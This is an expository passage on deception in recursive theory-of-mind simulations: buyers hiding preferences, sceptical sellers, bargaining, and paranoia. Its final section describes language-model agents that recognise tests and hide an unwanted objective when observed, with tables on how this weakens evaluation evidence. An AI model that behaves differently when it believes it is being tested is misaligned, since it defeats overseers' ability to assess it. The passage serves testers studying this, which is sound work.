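The level-2 buyer foresees this. Suppose the orange is worth 9.5 to her and is nine steps away, while the apple is worth 0.5 and is one step away. An honest buyer who made no random errors would fetch the orange and gain 0.5. The seller would then charge about 9 for oranges, so she would gain another 0.5 from her purchase, or 1 in total. If the level-2 buyer takes the apple instead, she loses 0.5. The seller learns little, because almost anyone would take a fruit that close, and charges about 5 for each. She then buys the orange for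 a gain of 4.5, or 4 in total.

In the simulations, the level-2 buyer always took the apple when it was within about two steps, regardless of her preferences. At longer distances, she understated her preferences. When the apple was seven steps away, an honest buyer would start choosing it once it was worth 7 to her, but the level-2 buyer waited until it was worth about 7.5. When she did choose the apple, the seller therefore underestimated how much she liked it.

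The level-3 seller knows that any buyer would take a nearby apple, so he ignores that choice and prices the fruits equally. As the apple gets farther away, he raises its price, but by less than the distance would justify. Once the apple is farther away than the orange, a buyer's choosing it is stronger evidence for him than for the trusting seller, because a bluffing buyer would have taken the orange.

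This scepticism makes it hard for the level-4 buyer to deceive. She manages small deceptions when the fruits are about equally far away, but otherwise behaves much like the level-2 buyer. In this game, at least, deeper reasoning soon stops helping.

### Measuring deception and scepticism

Alon and colleagues use three measures from information theory. The first, *mutual information*, is how much the buyer's choice reveals about her tastes on average. The other two use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence between the seller's prior and posterior shows how much he lets the choice affect his beliefs. The divergence between the buyer's real behaviour and the behaviour he expects shows how wrong his model of her is.

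The line gives simple values for all three in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The observer in this table trusts every actor and sees one step.

| Share of deceivers | What the step reveals | How far the observer's belief moves | Error in the observer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

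The trusting observer changes its belief just as much when the step reveals nothing. In Alon and colleagues' game, the level-2 buyer made her choice reveal much less, especially when one fruit was close. The level-3 seller responded by changing his beliefs less, and for some choices not at all.

The simulations gave the buyer no reward for deception itself. She hid her tastes only because doing so got her a lower price, and the seller became sceptical only to earn more. Earlier work had produced similar behaviour by adding a reward for hiding or revealing intentions. But all the agents were simulated and met only once. Alon and colleagues leave open how closely people follow the same pattern.

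### Reasoning at the wrong level

An observer who reasons at too low a level can be exploited for a long time. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver part of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. The level-1 receiver thinks the sender is either self-interested, in which case refusing low offers will lead to better ones, or random, in which case it should accept any offer.

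A level-2 sender pretends to be random. It opens with a generous offer that a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so the low offers don't count against the sender being random, and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

Reasoning at too high a level leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose every actor on the line is honest but the observer thinks 90% are deceivers. After seeing an actor take one step west, the observer gives A a probability of 0.805, when the correct figure is 0.119. If it expects deceivers to keep pretending, further steps west make it more confident in A.

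Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) connect this mistake to mental illness in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*. Their overly cautious agents believed that a sincere partner was trying to trick them, so they lost rewards. The paper suggests that paranoia may come from applying strategic reasoning to genuine behaviour, rather than from an inability to understand other minds. An earlier version of the work, *Between prudence and paranoia* (2023), studied what happens when agents that reason very deeply meet partners who play at random.

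An observer can reduce both risks by assigning a prior to each of several levels instead of assuming that the actor is exactly one level below. But it then has to plan for every level, and its conclusions will depend on how common it thinks deception is.

### Noticing deception without understanding it

An observer may also notice that something is wrong without working out what the deceiver is doing. The receiver in *ℵ-IPOMDP* can run two checks on each type of sender it knows about. One tests whether the pattern of offers is typical of that type, and the other tests whether the receiver's total earnings are typical of it. If no type passes both, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and refuses every further offer.

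These checks can detect what applying Bayes' rule did not. A random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of 12 offers, but few of those sequences have a low average. Random offers between 0 and 1 should average about 0.5, and 12 of them will average 0.2 or less under one time in a thousand.

The refusals hurt the receiver too, but the threat of them changes what the sender does. To pass as random, the sender has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn about as much as it would from a random sender. This narrowed the gap between the sender's and receiver's incomes. Stricter checks constrained the sender more but also caused more false alarms. With the strictest settings, the receiver often refused to deal with senders that really were random, and earned less from them.

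### Actions that are hard to fake

The level-3 seller trusted a long walk more than a short one, and the same reasoning applies on the line. A deceiver who wants A must make two extra moves for each false step west, one out and one back. If it is willing to make at most three extra moves to mislead the observer, it will take one false step but not two. With 10% deceivers, an observer who knows this can raise the probability of B to 0.968 after two steps west, instead of 0.886.

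However, the observer has to know roughly how much the deceiver would gain from the deception. If the gain were 5, the second step would be worth taking too. Sacrifices are therefore the best evidence when the stakes are low, and a patient deceiver may accept many small losses for one large gain.

An actor's behaviour when it believes it is unobserved is also useful evidence, because it then has no one to mislead. Suppose that 10% of actors deceive, and that an actor steps west while it knows it is being watched. Later, back at the start and with the same goal, it steps east when it thinks it is alone. The probability that it wants A is then 0.64, and the probability that it is a deceiver has risen from 0.10 to 0.29. One mismatch is weak evidence of deception because honest actors also make mistakes, but repeated mismatches would soon be convincing. The comparison fails if the actor suspects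 that someone is still watching.

Some animals seem to behave differently when observed. Alon and colleagues (2023) mention studies in which crows and their relatives used tricks to protect hidden food when another bird was watching. Only birds that had stolen food themselves did this.

### Language-model agents that recognise a test

Alon and colleagues see their buyer and seller as a simplified version of many interactions between people and AI systems, including conversations with language models. They argue that as the models get better at reasoning about others, people will need to monitor what they reveal about their knowledge and goals. In the simulations, reasoning about other minds led to deception only because the buyer and seller wanted different things.

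An observer can try to infer a language-model agent's objective by inverse planning. Tests are a convenient source of evidence because the tester controls the agent's options. But if the agent can tell a test from ordinary use, its behaviour in tests mainly shows what it does when observed.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has an unwanted objective. An agent with that objective would reveal it in half of the tests it mistook for ordinary use, and in none of those it recognised as tests. An agent with the intended objective always passes. The table shows the probability that the agent has the unwanted objective after it passes ten tests.

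| How often the agent recognises a test | Probability of the unwanted objective |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.01% |
| 80% of the time, independently for each test | 3.7% |
| 80% chance of recognising all ten, otherwise none | 8.2% |
| Always | 10% |

The third row may be more realistic than the second if the tests share a feature that lets the actor recognize them as tests. In that case, another hundred tests of the same kind would leave the figure at 8.2%.

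A failed test can also be harder to interpret if the agent recognized it as a test. An agent that thinks a situation is staged might do something it would avoid if the consequences were real. More tests help only if they differ in the features that reveal them as tests, so a tester may learn more from a few records of ordinary use than from many similar tests.
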